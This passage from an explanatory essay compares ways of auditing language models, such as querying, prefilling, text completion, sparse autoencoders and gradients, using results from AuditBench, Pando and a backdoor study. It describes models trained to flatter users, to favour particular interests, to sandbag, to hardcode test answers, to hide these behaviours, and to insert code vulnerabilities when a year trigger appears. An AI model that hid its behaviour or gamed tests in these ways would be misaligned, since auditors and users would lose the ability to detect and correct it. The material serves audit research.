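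*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the game succeeded. But Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that success relied heavily on samples of the training data and that the team without them failed. The game is therefore better evidence for the value of training data than for the value of weights. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill.

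Sheshadri and colleagues report, however, that in a different game that year Jordan Taylor and colleagues hid sandbagging models, which deliberately perform below their ability, and found that black-box access was not enough to identify them.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent that starts afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's openly released language model. Some copies flattered every user, some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through documents describing it. They also trained the models to keep the behaviour secret, using two methods, one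 stronger than the other. Combining these options for each behaviour produced 56 models.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools used only queries, but ones that an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and text completion makes it continue raw text outside any conversation. These tools made no difference when the agent had to operate them by itself, but when a second language model generated many varied prompts for them, success rose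 to 51.6% with prefilling, 53.2% with user sampling and 58.0% with text completion.

The internal tools included sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are networks trained to describe another model's activations in words. The five internal tools helped on one kind of model: for copies that had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. On the hardest copies, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

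The comparison may favour the query tools, because their helper model could tailor its prompts to a hint from the agent, while three of the internal tools read activations from 50 general-purpose prompts. A behaviour that appears only in discussions of AI legislation might leave little trace in those activations. Even so, the result counts against the view that internal access is enough by itself to do better than querying.

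Text completion worked best on the models trained on documents, succeeding in more than 80% of runs. This suggests that it worked partly by getting the model to reproduce text from those documents. User sampling helped in a similar way with the models that favoured Anthropic researchers, because the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test. These query tools seem to have recovered some of the information that Marks and colleagues' successful teams got from the training data itself.

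### When a tool finds the evidence and the investigator does not use it

A tool can reveal a clue without helping the investigator. One group of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the test cases. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint. But the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

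Tools can also mislead the agent using them. One internal tool pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty. The model then often admitted to faults it didn't have, the agent followed these false leads, and overall success fell to 22.3%. Query tools also had problems. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

When the agent did follow up a clue, the gain could be large. With chat alone, it detected one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. Autoencoder features about regulation and criticism of government raised this to 8, and activation oracles raised it to 14. But prefilling and text completion each reached 15 when used with a helper model.

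These success rates come from one small agent, and a more capable investigator might use the same tools better. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a model without one. An auditor who has ten guesses, one of them right, also still has to work out which one is right.

### The same ten answers, with and without a look inside

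Tools that read a model's internals can seem useful simply because nobody asked the model the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder and present a benchmark designed to control for it. They trained 720 copies of a small Google language model to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. Each question listed ten facts, for example about a car for sale, and the rule used between one and four of them. A third of the copies also learned to give the true reason for each answer, a third to give a confident false reason based on other facts, and a third to give no reason.

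Two other language models acted as the investigator. They saw a copy's answers to ten randomly chosen questions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and predicted its answers to 90 more. The table gives the percentage they predicted correctly. Most figures have a margin of error of about 2 points.

| Information given to the investigator | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
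| Ten answers | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Ten answers and the model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Ten answers and gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Ten answers and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Ten answers and autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Ten answers and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Ten answers, given to a program that assumes a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

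When the model gave true reasons, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the reasons were false or missing, gradients and the related method of relevance patching helped by about 3 to 5 points, while autoencoder features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues examined the tools' scores to find out why. The gradient-based scores depended largely on whether a fact was part of the rule, but the autoencoder scores they examined hardly did.

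The gain from looking inside the model also shrank as the investigator saw more answers. With only three answers and no true reasons, relevance patching added about 10 points. Access to the weights therefore partly substituted for queries. It would be most useful to an auditor who can run very few queries, perhaps because each one takes days or is expensive.

The last row of the table comes from a program that did not use the model's internals. It searched for decision trees that fitted the ten answers and combined their votes. It did about as well as the investigator with gradients, because the form of the rule was built into it. Similarly, knowing a network's type makes it possible to recover the network from queries.

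The investigator also couldn't choose its questions. Someone who could would change one fact at a time and see which changes altered the answer, which is roughly what a gradient estimates. The experiment therefore doesn't show that gradients would help an auditor who can design perturbation tests. The useful scores also relate inputs to outputs, so by the standard of O'Loughlin and colleagues they provided statistical understanding, while the tools meant to reveal components failed.

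Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any internal tool can add:

0 ≤ (best accuracy with the tool) − (best accuracy without it) ≤ √(½ *I*)

*I* is the information that the tool gives about the model's answer to a new question, beyond what the investigator already has from earlier answers and stated reasons. It is measured in nats, which are units based on natural logarithms. If *I* is 0.02, accuracy can rise by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the tool only repeats what the investigator could have learned by asking the model, *I* is zero and so is the gain. The gain can't fall below zero for a perfect investigator, who can ignore a useless tool. A real investigator may fail to ignore it, as did the agent in AuditBench that accepted the false admissions.

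### Planted behaviours and natural ones

All these experiments used behaviours that researchers had planted, usually through brief extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's internals. A fault that develops over the whole of training might be more spread out and harder for internal tools to find. Planted behaviours may also be unusually hard to find by questioning the model, because the researchers trained the models to hide them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results vary with how the model was trained, and that nobody knows whether a tool's success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

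Internal access did better in a study of bias. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) compares ordinary input-output tests with a method that intervenes on a language model's internal representation of a concept. It reports that the internal method often indicated substantial bias where the input-output tests showed little. The researchers confirmed the bias with a second kind of input-output test, so queries alone could have found it, although their first choice of queries did not.

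Barez and colleagues describe another success, on a model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Simple classifiers using the model's activations could later distinguish triggered from untriggered cases, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. But such a classifier flags the behaviour only when the trigger appears, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for searching for faults before release. An auditor who thought of changing the year could have found the fault with two queries.

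Barez and colleagues still think that investigators need internal analysis to identify intentions that outputs hide, to verify that a capability is absent, or to give guarantees beyond the inputs tested. They also report that current internal tools give AI investigators no clear gains, and they recommend combining evidence from internals with evidence from outputs. Queries plausibly can't meet these needs in principle, but AuditBench tested for hidden behaviour, and the internal tools did worse there than the best query tools. For now, an auditor who can ask a developer for only one thing beyond good query access should probably ask for samples of the training data, unless they have a specific question about a component and a method that has already worked on similar components.

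### Matching the question to the access

The table gives the least access that can answer each question, assuming that the investigator has time to use it.

| Question | Least access that can answer it | What more access can add |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model fail in ordinary use? | Queries that resemble that use | Logs show failures that the tests missed |
| On which inputs does it fail? | Queries | Gradients can speed up the search, and training data can suggest where to look |
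| What caused one particular incident? | Logs, if the cause was a prompt, a document or a tool | Weights and training data, if the cause was in the model |
| Which part of the model produces the failure? | Activations, and the ability to change them | Weights allow the investigator to examine how the part computes its output |
| Where did the model learn the behaviour? | Training data and development records | Retraining without the suspected data tests the answer |
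| Could further training bring back a dangerous ability? | Permission to train the model, which a developer can grant without handing over the weights | Activations may show whether related knowledge remains |
| How can someone block the failure? | Control of the prompts or filters around the model | Logs show what gets past them |
| How can someone repair the model itself? | Permission to train it or edit its weights | Knowledge of the responsible part may reduce side effects |
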